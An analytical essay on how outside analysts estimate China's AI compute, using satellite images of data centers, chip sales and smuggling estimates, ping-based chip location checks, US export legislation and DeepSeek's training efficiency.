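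The interval covers only Horinger, but Colossus 2 is much better documented. SpaceX's IPO prospectus described about 440,000 Nvidia processors installed in stages, or 1.1 million H100-equivalents at roughly 2.5 each. American sites are generally easier to estimate because American companies disclose more, so most of the uncertainty in such comparisons is on the Chinese side.

One way to find an upper limit for the site's compute is to set aside the evidence about its chips. If Huawei had filled all four buildings to their full 286 MW with the same Nvidia chips as Colossus 2, the campus would have about 336,000 H100-equivalents, or 30% of what Colossus 2 had in August. This is very unlikely, because China's leading chipmaker would have had to fill its flagship AI site with a rival's banned products. But it shows that the cooling units are enough to set a fairly low ceiling on the site's compute,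 even if every guess about its chips is wrong. The ceiling would rise to about 42% if the cooling model was also too low by a factor of 1.4.

According to Epoch AI's table, the world's largest data center in August 2024 was a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, with about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger reached that size two years later, and in the meantime the record had doubled about every seven months. Yet most of that year's estimates put Chinese models only four to nine months behind American ones, so the size of a country's largest data center is a poor guide to how good its models are.

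### Checking the method where more is known

The first CIA analysts to look for Soviet missile bases had no photograph of a confirmed base for comparison. Analysts of data centers are much better off because they can test their methods on American sites and check the results against what the owners and local utilities report.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* looks at Colossus, an older data center that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis. Epoch AI's cooling model put its power at roughly 200 to 500 MW, and the published expected capacity was 300 MW. The range includes the published figure, but it is wide enough that it would also have included 220 or 480 MW. The comparison isn't fully independent, because the report's author had helped analyze images for Epoch AI's database.

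The electrical equipment at Colossus gave a tighter estimate. The Memphis utility had said that one new substation, where the site takes power from the grid, would supply 150 MW. Photographs showed another of about the same size, which suggested another 150 MW, and the utility later announced that xAI would receive that amount. The first substation was actually supplying 142 MW, and an older one nearby supplied the other 8 MW.

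Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* reports a later comparison, from May 2026, when Anthropic rented the whole site and announced that it had more than 300 MW and over 220,000 chips. Epoch AI's estimates were 340 MW and 230,000 chips. By then Epoch AI was also relying on chip numbers Musk had published, so the comparison mostly confirms that Musk's numbers were about right.

Colossus 2 is a better test of estimating power from visible coolers. SpaceX's prospectus implied that the AI servers there used at least 830 MW in June 2026. Adding Epoch AI's usual 14% for networking and other equipment brings the total to at least 946 MW. The coolers visible at the site could support about 850 MW, 10% less than that total. In the fall of 2025, the first group of chips there needed about 239 MW, and the visible chillers could have supported 200 MW.

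At the sites where Epoch AI has another figure for comparison, the cooling model's estimates are between 77% and 118% of that figure. These are good results, but Epoch AI also used the comparison figures to adjust the model, and the model's largest errors were larger before the adjustment. The model will probably be less accurate on unfamiliar equipment. Epoch AI estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, and product specifications would allow an error of up to a factor of two.

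The worst known mistake came from misidentifying cooling equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model produced an estimate of 1.5 GW. They noticed the mistake because the building was far too small to use that much power. They might not have caught it if the estimate had been plausible, and the same mistake would be easier to make in a country whose equipment they know less well.

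The Federation of American Scientists also used satellite photographs to check a company's progress. In October 2024 Khazna, a data center developer in the United Arab Emirates, announced that it had begun work on a 100 MW site in Ajman and would have it operating by the third quarter of 2025. A free satellite image from the day before shows disturbed ground and the outline of the site. On 21 April 2025 the company said that the steel structures were complete, but a photograph taken 18 days earlier shows that the foundations were unfinished, and in late August part of the foundation was still bare. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The April announcement had already moved the end of the first phase to December 2026.

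Khazna had an ordinary commercial reason to sound further ahead than it was. In 1959 CIA analysts accepted Khrushchev's claim that he was mass-producing missiles, because they had no good way to check it. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* reported in August 2026 on a Chinese site that would be much larger than Horinger, and it would be useful to check that claim. If the 1 GW is IT power and the chips are as efficient as Horinger's, the site would have about 480,000 H100-equivalents. But three months later Cottier and Bye named only Bayin Ulanqab and Wuhu as Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Either most of that gigawatt was not yet running or their search missed the country's largest data center, and photographs of the site could show which.

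### The doubts of Heim and Pilz

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI hardware, argued that satellite images would be of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they thought it difficult to determine the number or type of chips at a site, or how much power it was using. The federation agrees that satellites cannot photograph hardware indoors, but argues that images can still independently show whether construction is going ahead and support broad estimates of a site's capacity.

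The later evidence favors the reply on power. Estimates within about 20% of a known figure are good enough for most purposes, and nobody had published a set of them when Heim and Pilz were writing. Heim and Pilz were largely right about chips. Epoch AI gets its chip types from sales records and company documents rather than from photographs, and the revision at Wuhu shows how much can depend on the chip type. A government can tell from the coolers alone whether Huawei has a site to rival Colossus 2, but it needs to know about the chips to tell whether China's compute grew by 30% or by 60% in a year.

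Heim and Pilz's doubt about power in use is also still partly justified, because cooling units only indicate how much power a building could draw. Vapor and moving fans show that something is on, but not whether the building is running at 20% or 80% of capacity.

Thermal cameras, which photograph heat instead of reflected light, may help with this. In March 2026, the London company SatVu launched HotSat-2, a thermal satellite that can distinguish features about 3.5 meters across. That should be enough to compare the roofs, chillers and substations of a large site. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* promises investors proof that a site has started up, often days or weeks before any announcement. SatVu is selling the images, and it hasn't yet published the sort of comparison with known sites that Epoch AI has. Thermal cameras work at night, but clouds block heat radiation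 as well as visible light.

Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reproduces a thermal image of a cryptocurrency mine in Rockdale, Texas, taken by SatVu's first satellite. The mine's machines give off heat much as AI servers do but are useless for training a model, so a thermal image would need the same supporting evidence about chips as an ordinary photograph.

### How much warning construction gives

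Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first AI building was running 20 months later. On average the buildings took about two years from the first work on the shell to full operation. Soviet launch complexes took about as long, and an observer gets a similar kind of warning. In August 2026 only one more AI building was under construction. Epoch AI expects it to open in February 2028 and to bring the campus to about 141,000 H100-equivalents, which is also the top of the current interval. It expects Colossus 2 to have 1.8 million H100-equivalents one year earlier.

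Other sites have gone up much faster. SpaceX's AI company began clearing land for Colossus 2, next to an existing building, in February 2025. By October, less than eight months later, it had about 278,000 H100-equivalents running there, more than three times Horinger's present compute. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Chinese builders routinely finish 100 MW data centers in less than a year. Huawei could also replace the chips in a finished building with better ones, and a photograph would show no change if the old coolers could handle the new chips.

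One unconfirmed report suggests that Horinger could eventually grow to 50 buildings. The three now running average 27,000 H100-equivalents each, so 50 like them would have about 1.35 million, more than Colossus 2 had in August. But filling those buildings would take nearly 1.8 million Ascend 910C chips, about twice as many as Huawei had sold to all its customers by March 2026. Like the American estimates of what one Soviet missile factory could produce, the calculation leaves out the bottleneck. For Soviet missiles it was launch sites, and for Chinese computing it seems to be chips, since Everlyn and colleagues describe a chip shortage and many vacant data centers. Analysts using satellite photographs would overestimate Chinese capacity if they assumed that each new hall soon filled up.

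### What a search of this kind can rule out

An estimate of one site gives little information about sites that nobody has looked at. Epoch AI mostly finds data centers through news reports, company announcements, permits and other databases, then looks at photographs. Its search for some Amazon buildings in Mississippi was typical. The New York Times had reported on the project, and other sources gave the county. Analysts then looked through images of the county until they saw a large patch of freshly cleared land, and compared the buildings on it with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

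Corona searched the Soviet Union very differently, photographing land beside railways whether or not anyone had reported a missile there. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite photography poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. From above, a large data hall without its distinctive equipment looks like a warehouse. Some Amazon designs have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Detailed images are also expensive, at hundreds to thousands of dollars each, and Epoch AI prefers pixels of 30 centimeters or less for counting fans. The free European images it uses to spot construction have pixels 10 meters across, coarser than Corona's first film.

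Even so, the search has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced a database of 13 American sites with about 15% of the AI compute delivered worldwide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* put the share at 26% at the end of March 2026, based on 5.2 million H100-equivalents operating at known sites and a world total of 20.2 million estimated from chip sales. By late November the database covered 99 sites, and on 3 December Epoch AI estimated that they held 46% of world compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

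The 46% figure is a share of the world's AI compute, most of which is in the United States, so using it directly in the search coverage formula would not give the chance of finding a hidden Chinese data center. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart drawn from the same data, notes that only three of the 86 sites in September 2026 were Chinese, and attributes this to the limits of open sources rather than to where compute is. Epoch AI has since added more Chinese sites. Five of them, the four in the table above and a newly opened one in Ulanqab, total about 337,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* implies that China had about 2 million at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, so those five sites account for roughly a sixth of China's total.

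If a hidden site the size of Horinger had the same one-in-six chance of being in the database, a planner who thought it 50% likely that such a site existed should still think it about 45% likely after finding none there. The public database of 2026 provides about as little evidence about medium-sized hidden sites in China as the U-2's photographs did about a single Soviet launch complex.

The city of Ulanqab had attracted 84 data center projects by the end of 2025, according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026). The local statistics bureau reported that data services there used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, an average of about 920 MW. The only Ulanqab site that Epoch AI counted as running in those months was Bayin Ulanqab, with 221 MW of IT power. Cooling adds to a site's consumption about as much as idle time reduces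 it, so Epoch AI had probably identified about a quarter of the city's data center load.

The electricity figure also limits how much other compute the city could have. If all 920 MW went to Huawei chips as efficient as Horinger's, the whole city would have about 440,000 H100-equivalents, or 40% of what Colossus 2 had in August. A secret site might not appear in the bureau's statistics, but its power station or transmission lines would be hard to hide from a satellite.

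Work by Everlyn and colleagues suggests that the gaps come as much from limited effort and the language barrier as from the limits of the cameras. They mapped more than 1,000 Chinese data centers with a combined capacity of over 24 GW, compared with 56 GW in the United States, and noted that most of the primary sources are in Chinese. SemiAnalysis sells this data to businesses. The data covers all kinds of data centers and does not yet identify which ones house AI chips, but a government could start from a list like this and photograph the roof of every building on it.

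A single hidden site as large as Colossus 2 would be much harder to miss. With Ascend chips, it would need about 1.5 million chips and 2.3 GW of IT power, nearly a tenth of the data center capacity that SemiAnalysis mapped in China. With the best Nvidia chips, it would need about 950 MW and would still be more than four times as large as any of the five Chinese sites. Cottier and Bye also searched the main Chinese data center regions and looked closely at several of the largest candidates, so their coverage of very large sites must be far better than one in six, though nobody has measured it. If their coverage were 90%, finding nothing would lower a 50% chance that such a site exists to about 9%.

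A government that wanted to avoid notice could spread the same compute over 14 sites the size of Horinger. If each site had an independent one-in-six chance of being found, the probability of missing all 14 would be only 8%. But finding one would reveal much less than finding an SS-7 missile complex did in 1961, because the complex had only one use, while a 170 MW data center looks like the dozens of others that Chinese companies have built to serve customers. Its owner would probably have announced it, too.

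Some of the compute that Chinese companies use is outside China. Everlyn and colleagues expect Chinese companies to be leasing almost 4 GW of data center capacity abroad by 2029, twice as much as in 2026. That figure excludes the hundreds of thousands of AI chips that Chinese companies rent from Western cloud companies, which are in the same buildings as the chips other customers use.

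## Tracking AI chips after they are sold

By late 2026, Epoch AI's satellite search had found sites with only about a sixth of China's compute. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) had already treated data on verified Chinese systems as a lower bound, because so little is public. Analysts can also estimate how many advanced AI chips exist without locating data centers, because few companies design the chips and the largest report their sales to investors. They then have to work out where the chips went, which gets harder each time a chip changes hands.

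### Adding up a country's chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates world totals from earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' coverage. Epoch AI separately uses customs records and domestic production figures to divide compute among countries. It estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. With a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, the United States would have roughly 14 million and China 2 million.

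*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by the analyst Aqib Zakaria for ChinaTalk, adds up the compute that Chinese companies get through every channel. The last column of the table divides the top of each range by the best guess. The highest ratios show where someone planning for the worst case has most to worry about.

| Source of compute | Best guess (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Top ÷ best guess |
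|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.2 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 1.2 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 3.0 |
| Chips used remotely in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 1.8 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 1.7 |

The first three rows are chips inside China and add up to 1.8 million, close to the 2 million that Epoch AI's share implies. Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino instead estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models, and also got about 2.8 million. The two compared results only after finishing. Even so, Zakaria was confident of his figure only to within a factor of ten.

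His overall range runs almost exactly from the sum of the four low estimates to the sum of the four high ones, so China would reach 4.8 million only if every source were near its maximum. Carl Kaysen objected in 1963 when McNamara's staff combined six pessimistic assumptions in the same way. If the errors in the four estimates are independent, the range shrinks to roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. It may be narrower still, since a company that can rent chips in Malaysia has less reason to smuggle them.

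Epoch AI estimates Huawei's chip output from its supply of high-bandwidth memory, the scarcest component, which feeds data to the processor. In 2026 Huawei could draw on stockpiled, smuggled and Chinese-made memory, plus a slower substitute. Epoch AI calculates that this was enough for 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's output for the year was 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100-equivalents. Even in a worst case for 2028, in which Huawei smuggled ten times as much memory as China's own makers could supply, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

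### China's official figure

The Chinese government puts the country's AI computing capacity at 1,882 exaflops. An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second, and converting the figure into a number of chips requires knowing what kind of operation the officials counted. An H100 runs at about one petaflop (a thousandth of an exaflop) on 16-bit numbers and about two on 8-bit numbers, which need less circuitry. Epoch AI and Zakaria define the H100-equivalent by 8-bit speed.

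The officials' figure of 1,882 exaflops equals about 1.9 million H100s if they counted 16-bit operations, or about 950,000 if they counted 8-bit operations. If they counted 32-bit operations, it would equal 28 million, more than all the AI compute in the world. The 16-bit reading is the most likely, and it roughly matches the outside estimates. A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a figure of 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025 in a government speech, which equals about 1.6 million H100s, again counting 16-bit operations.

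This conversion is easy to get wrong. Nvidia rates its B300 chip at 13.5 petaflops on 4-bit numbers. Dividing the Chinese total by that figure would give the equivalent of 140,000 B300s, but a like-for-like comparison gives about 750,000. The official total may also leave out smuggled chips, whose owners have little reason to report them.

H100-equivalents can understate a chip's usefulness because they measure arithmetic performance but don't measure memory. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. Yet Zakaria considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 at running finished models because of its high memory bandwidth.

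### How many chips smugglers have moved

Smugglers usually buy chips through a shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia, relabel them and ship them on. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that studies illicit networks, also found restricted chips reaching China through purchases by universities. In trade statistics for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

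Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two estimates. The first starts with chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted from the legal supply chain or missing, about 157,000 in total (282,000 H100-equivalents). Two cases account for most of them. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to Bloomberg, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Courts have not yet ruled on most of these allegations.

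Nobody knows what share of smuggling such cases reveal. Epoch AI chose 25% as its middle value, partly because investigators detect about that share of tax evasion, and allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. Dividing 282,000 by 80% gives about 350,000 H100-equivalents, and dividing by 10% gives 2.8 million. After discounting doubtful allegations, Epoch AI estimated a median of 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

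The second estimate starts with sellers in China, where trading in these chips is legal. Reporters had found dozens of these sellers. Epoch AI multiplied a likely number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by a likely volume for each (about 200 to 12,000 chips a year), then added an allowance for buyers who bypass the market. This gave 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The figure in the table is the average of the two estimates. Its range is narrower than that of either estimate, and perhaps slightly too narrow, because both draw on some of the same cases.

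| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 (20,000–800,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

The estimate in the first row comes from a model by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI converted it to H100-equivalents. Both later estimates build on the CNAS model. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025, which agrees with Epoch AI's chip count. ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 is similar but measures compute, not the number of chips.

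Zakaria's best guesses for legal purchases and Chinese production add up to 1.36 million H100-equivalents. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling brings the total inside China to 2.0 million. Epoch's low estimate brings it to about 1.7 million and its high estimate to almost 3.0 million, in which case smugglers would have supplied more than half of China's chips. A planner who prepared for this upper bound would assume that China had about 1.5 times as much compute as the best guess. The United States would still have nearly five times as much as China.

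### Locating a chip by its reply time

Location verification is any method of checking which country or site a chip is in after its sale. Satellite navigation would be the obvious choice, but the signals often cannot get through data center walls and are easy to fake. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes an alternative based on delay. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip answers, and the server times the exchange. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond and has to go both ways, so:

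maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time / 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark server. Suppose a company in Malaysia has bought the chip and the landmark is in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km away, so an answer within 10 milliseconds rules out Hainan and anywhere farther away. Several landmarks can narrow the area further, since the chip must be within the maximum distance calculated for each one.

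A smuggler can delay an answer but cannot make it travel faster than light does in the cable, so a fast answer shows that whatever sent it is nearby. A slow answer may mean that the chip has moved, that the network is busy, or that the cable takes an indirect route. The chip signs its answer with a secret cryptographic key stored in its hardware to keep another machine from answering in its place. If someone extracts the key, a computer in Malaysia could answer for a chip in China.

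According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best. That is more than enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but it may not be enough to distinguish between towns on opposite sides of China's border with Vietnam.

The method also works only when the chip is switched on and connected. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that it gives little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. A smuggled chip that never connects to a landmark gives no response, but neither does a broken chip or a spare on a shelf, so someone has to go and look to tell them apart. IAPS suggests using delay as a first check and sending inspectors, or asking for a video tour, when something seems wrong.

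### What CSET found

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, assesses whether tracking chips after sale is worthwhile. It compares physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. A method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and the delay method, which the paper calls ping-based verification, met all four standards.

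They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips each method would detect per dollar. Physical inspections did not detect more than pings in any of them. Feldgoise and his colleagues therefore recommend a central ping system, with inspections to follow up leads. They would let companies choose their own methods during a trial period, before the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, decides what to require. They also want a certified third party to run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

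Earlier estimates of the system's cost were low. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported in 2025 that IAPS researchers thought the necessary firmware update might cost less than $1 million. They expected to need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. CSET calls the cost of deployment feasible but "non-trivial", and it is cautious about the benefits. Location checks would give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money on evasion, but they have "significant shortcomings" that Feldgoise and his colleagues think advocates have neglected. Feldgoise told Tavenner that it is unknowable how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

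Location checks could also help analysts estimate China's compute. Most of the uncertainty about smuggling comes from not knowing how much of it goes undetected. In a hypothetical case, investigators catch smugglers with 100,000 chips. If investigators detect anywhere from 10% to 80% of smuggled chips, the true total is between 125,000 and 1 million. If a working location system narrowed the detection rate to between 60% and 90%, the total would be between about 110,000 and 170,000. The top of the range would fall by a factor of six, even if smugglers moved as many chips as before.

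That would help only against future smuggling. The chips already in China will not respond to messages from American servers, and neither will Huawei's chips, which provide a growing share of the country's compute.

### The Chip Security Act and the back-door dispute

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains, it would require advanced chips to have a "chip security mechanism" before export, and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion. The first version allowed 180 days to put this into effect. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 allows a year and lets the Commerce Department choose among mechanisms, including periodic audits at the customer's site. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that owners who know when an audit is coming can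 move chips in or out before the auditors arrive, so inspections should be random or at very short notice.

Supporters have been trying to attach the act to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Tech* (2026), a news report reposted on Senator Jim Banks' website, said in July that senators would include the act in a package of amendments. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defense bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip measures for the first time on 3 December. The act was still not law, and observers expected the final text of the defense bill later that month.

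Industry groups had opposed the act from the start. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and others asked the House committee to reconsider its "burdensome" tracking requirements and to study their feasibility first. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking chips in real time cannot work on a large scale, because they sit inside servers in complicated and often opaque facilities. This argument is stronger against continuous tracking than against an occasional ping, which only has to show roughly where a chip is.

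Chinese authorities raised a different objection in the summer of 2025, when they questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, apparently alarmed by the proposals in Washington. Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and a backdoor would give secret access to it. Supporters of the bill answer that it requires neither. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause saying that nobody may read the bill as requiring a kill switch or a geofence, which would stop a chip working outside a permitted area.

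The supporters are right that a chip can answer a timed message without letting the sender control it. But a foreign buyer cannot easily confirm that the new firmware does nothing else, and may not want to depend on an American promise. If enough buyers chose Huawei instead, the US government could track less of the world's compute. That risk is modest outside China for now, because Huawei makes so few AI chips.

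### Nvidia's tracking tool

Nvidia's position had shifted by the end of 2026. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any AI chips being diverted. On 30 November 2026, three days before he was due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee, Nvidia announced an expansion of its export control programs. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the company will require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. The software checks the identity and location of chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, and Nvidia will continue its own visits to customers' sites.

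Fleet Intelligence estimates where chips are from data that servers report about themselves and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). At the time of the announcement, Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 chips, less than 2% of the number Epoch AI expected Nvidia to produce that year. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no starting date, no list of chips and no penalty for companies that refuse. Nvidia says the signed reports work only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so they exclude the H100s and H200s that made up most of the smuggling in 2024.

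The arrangement also falls short of CSET's advice about conflicts of interest, since the seller of the chips provides the tool that checks on its own customers. Still, the neoclouds are a sensible place to begin, because the new requirement covers companies like Megaspeed, with its 50,000 missing processors.

### Why location does not show who uses a chip

A chip in Malaysia can pass every location check while a company in Beijing rents it. The company sends instructions and data over the internet and receives the results the same way. The landmark server checks only the chip's location, not the job it is running. American rules have generally allowed such rentals, with some restrictions on the customer and the use. Estimates of who owns chips also do not show who uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use.

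Remote use is the largest entry in Zakaria's table and the one he trusts least. He estimated it from known projects in Southeast Asia, especially a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, and from tender documents and reports about other regions. He added an allowance for projects nobody had found. The four major American cloud companies declined to tell him how much of their compute serves Chinese customers. Another analysis, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts the amount between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is a ceiling that Chinese companies are very unlikely to be near. But a planner who strictly assumed the worst case would add it to the 2 million inside China and conclude that the country could use more than half of the world's AI compute.

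Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use this rented compute for large training runs, because of the delay in communicating over long distances. One of his readers disagreed, and seems to be right. The chips in a training run constantly exchange data, but they can all be in the same building in Johor, and the engineers in Beijing need only send instructions and collect the finished model. The reader thought Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

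A government has to ask cloud companies who is renting their chips. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around export controls through data centers in third countries, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). The rule requires a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, and Nvidia has promised to apply the remote-access rules worldwide. The government had already set similar conditions on licenses to sell China some chips just below the American frontier. License holders must identify the eventual users and prevent unauthorized remote access, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

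Identifying the customer is difficult because a Chinese company can rent chips through a subsidiary or a shell company, much as smugglers use such companies to buy them. Even the customer's real name does not reveal whether the chips are training a model or serving users. To determine that, the cloud company would need records of the work the chips are doing.

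## DeepSeek and what a compute count leaves out

A government that knew where every AI chip was and who was using it would still have to judge what those chips could produce. The equivalent judgment was easy in 1961 because each Soviet launcher could fire one missile with one warhead, so the number of launchers gave a good idea of the damage they could do. In January 2025 DeepSeek, then a little-known Chinese company, released a model called R1 that persuaded many investors and officials that chips were a much poorer guide to AI capabilities.

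### What DeepSeek had already published

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before American export controls began in October 2022. DeepSeek's engineers described a cluster of that size in a paper in August 2024. By then they had also published their "mixture of experts" design, one of their main ways of saving compute. It divides a model into many parts and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. Liang Wenfeng, who founded both companies, told an interviewer that summer that his problem was the chip embargo, not money.

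On 26 December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, the model on which it built R1, with a technical report on its training. V3 had 671 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, but used only 37 billion of them at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text. A standard approximation multiplies active parameters by tokens and then by six, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a tenth of what the largest training runs of that year used. DeepSeek reported that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia had designed for China. That is about 57 days, and it would cost $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

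The $5.6 million covered only V3's official training. It excluded salaries and, as DeepSeek's report stated, earlier research and experiments. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, thinks the final run may account for a fifth or less of the compute a company spends on developing a model, which would put V3's computing bill at $28 million or more. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had about 50,000 Nvidia chips in servers worth about $1.6 billion. DeepSeek did not confirm this, but if it was right, V3's final run used less than 1% of the chip-hours the two companies had in a year.

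DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 with reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that has a model attempt problems and strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In September 2025 the company reported in Nature that this stage had added only $294,000 to the cost.

### The shock of January 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The model roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming, and anyone could download it. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry. Howard Lutnick, his nominee for commerce secretary, told senators that DeepSeek had found ways around the export controls to buy large numbers of Nvidia chips.

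DeepSeek's training cost had been public for a month, and many people compared the cost of one run with the entire budgets of American companies. Secrecy had sustained belief in the missile gap, but DeepSeek's documents were public and few people outside the field had read them. Nvidia's shares passed their earlier high by the end of June.

V3's efficiency still needed explaining. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, had taken about 31 million H100 chip-hours to train, 11 times as many chip-hours as V3, and V3 did better on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek reported. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that V3 was about where the normal decline in costs would have put it. Amodei supported export controls and had a reason to play the model down. But Meta's model was easy to beat on efficiency because it used all its parameters for every token, and nobody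 outside OpenAI or Anthropic knew how efficient their training had become.

Much about DeepSeek's hardware is still uncertain. In a transcript of a private investor meeting that leaked in July 2026, Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's recent B-series. Cunningham calculates that these chips could handle most of DeepSeek's customer traffic and much of its reinforcement learning on about 23 MW, less than a seventh of what was running at Horinger. Huawei's chips did some of the training for DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, but Cunningham found no proof that they did the first and most expensive stage. He thinks DeepSeek still reserves its Nvidia chips for that stage.

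### Chips multiplied by efficiency

Developers can improve algorithms, data and training techniques so that a model reaches the same capability with less computation. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* treats this as a gain in compute efficiency, and a simple product relates it to the number of chips:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a rival has a tenth of the leader's chips but gets three times as much from each, its effective compute is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, or 30% of the leader's, but an observer who counted only chips would put it at 10%. The Minuteman III caused a similar problem in the 1970s, because Soviet satellites could photograph its launchers but not the three warheads on the missile inside each one. The Soviets could still learn about the warheads by watching flight tests, whereas a company can test a better algorithm indoors, where outsiders can't watch.

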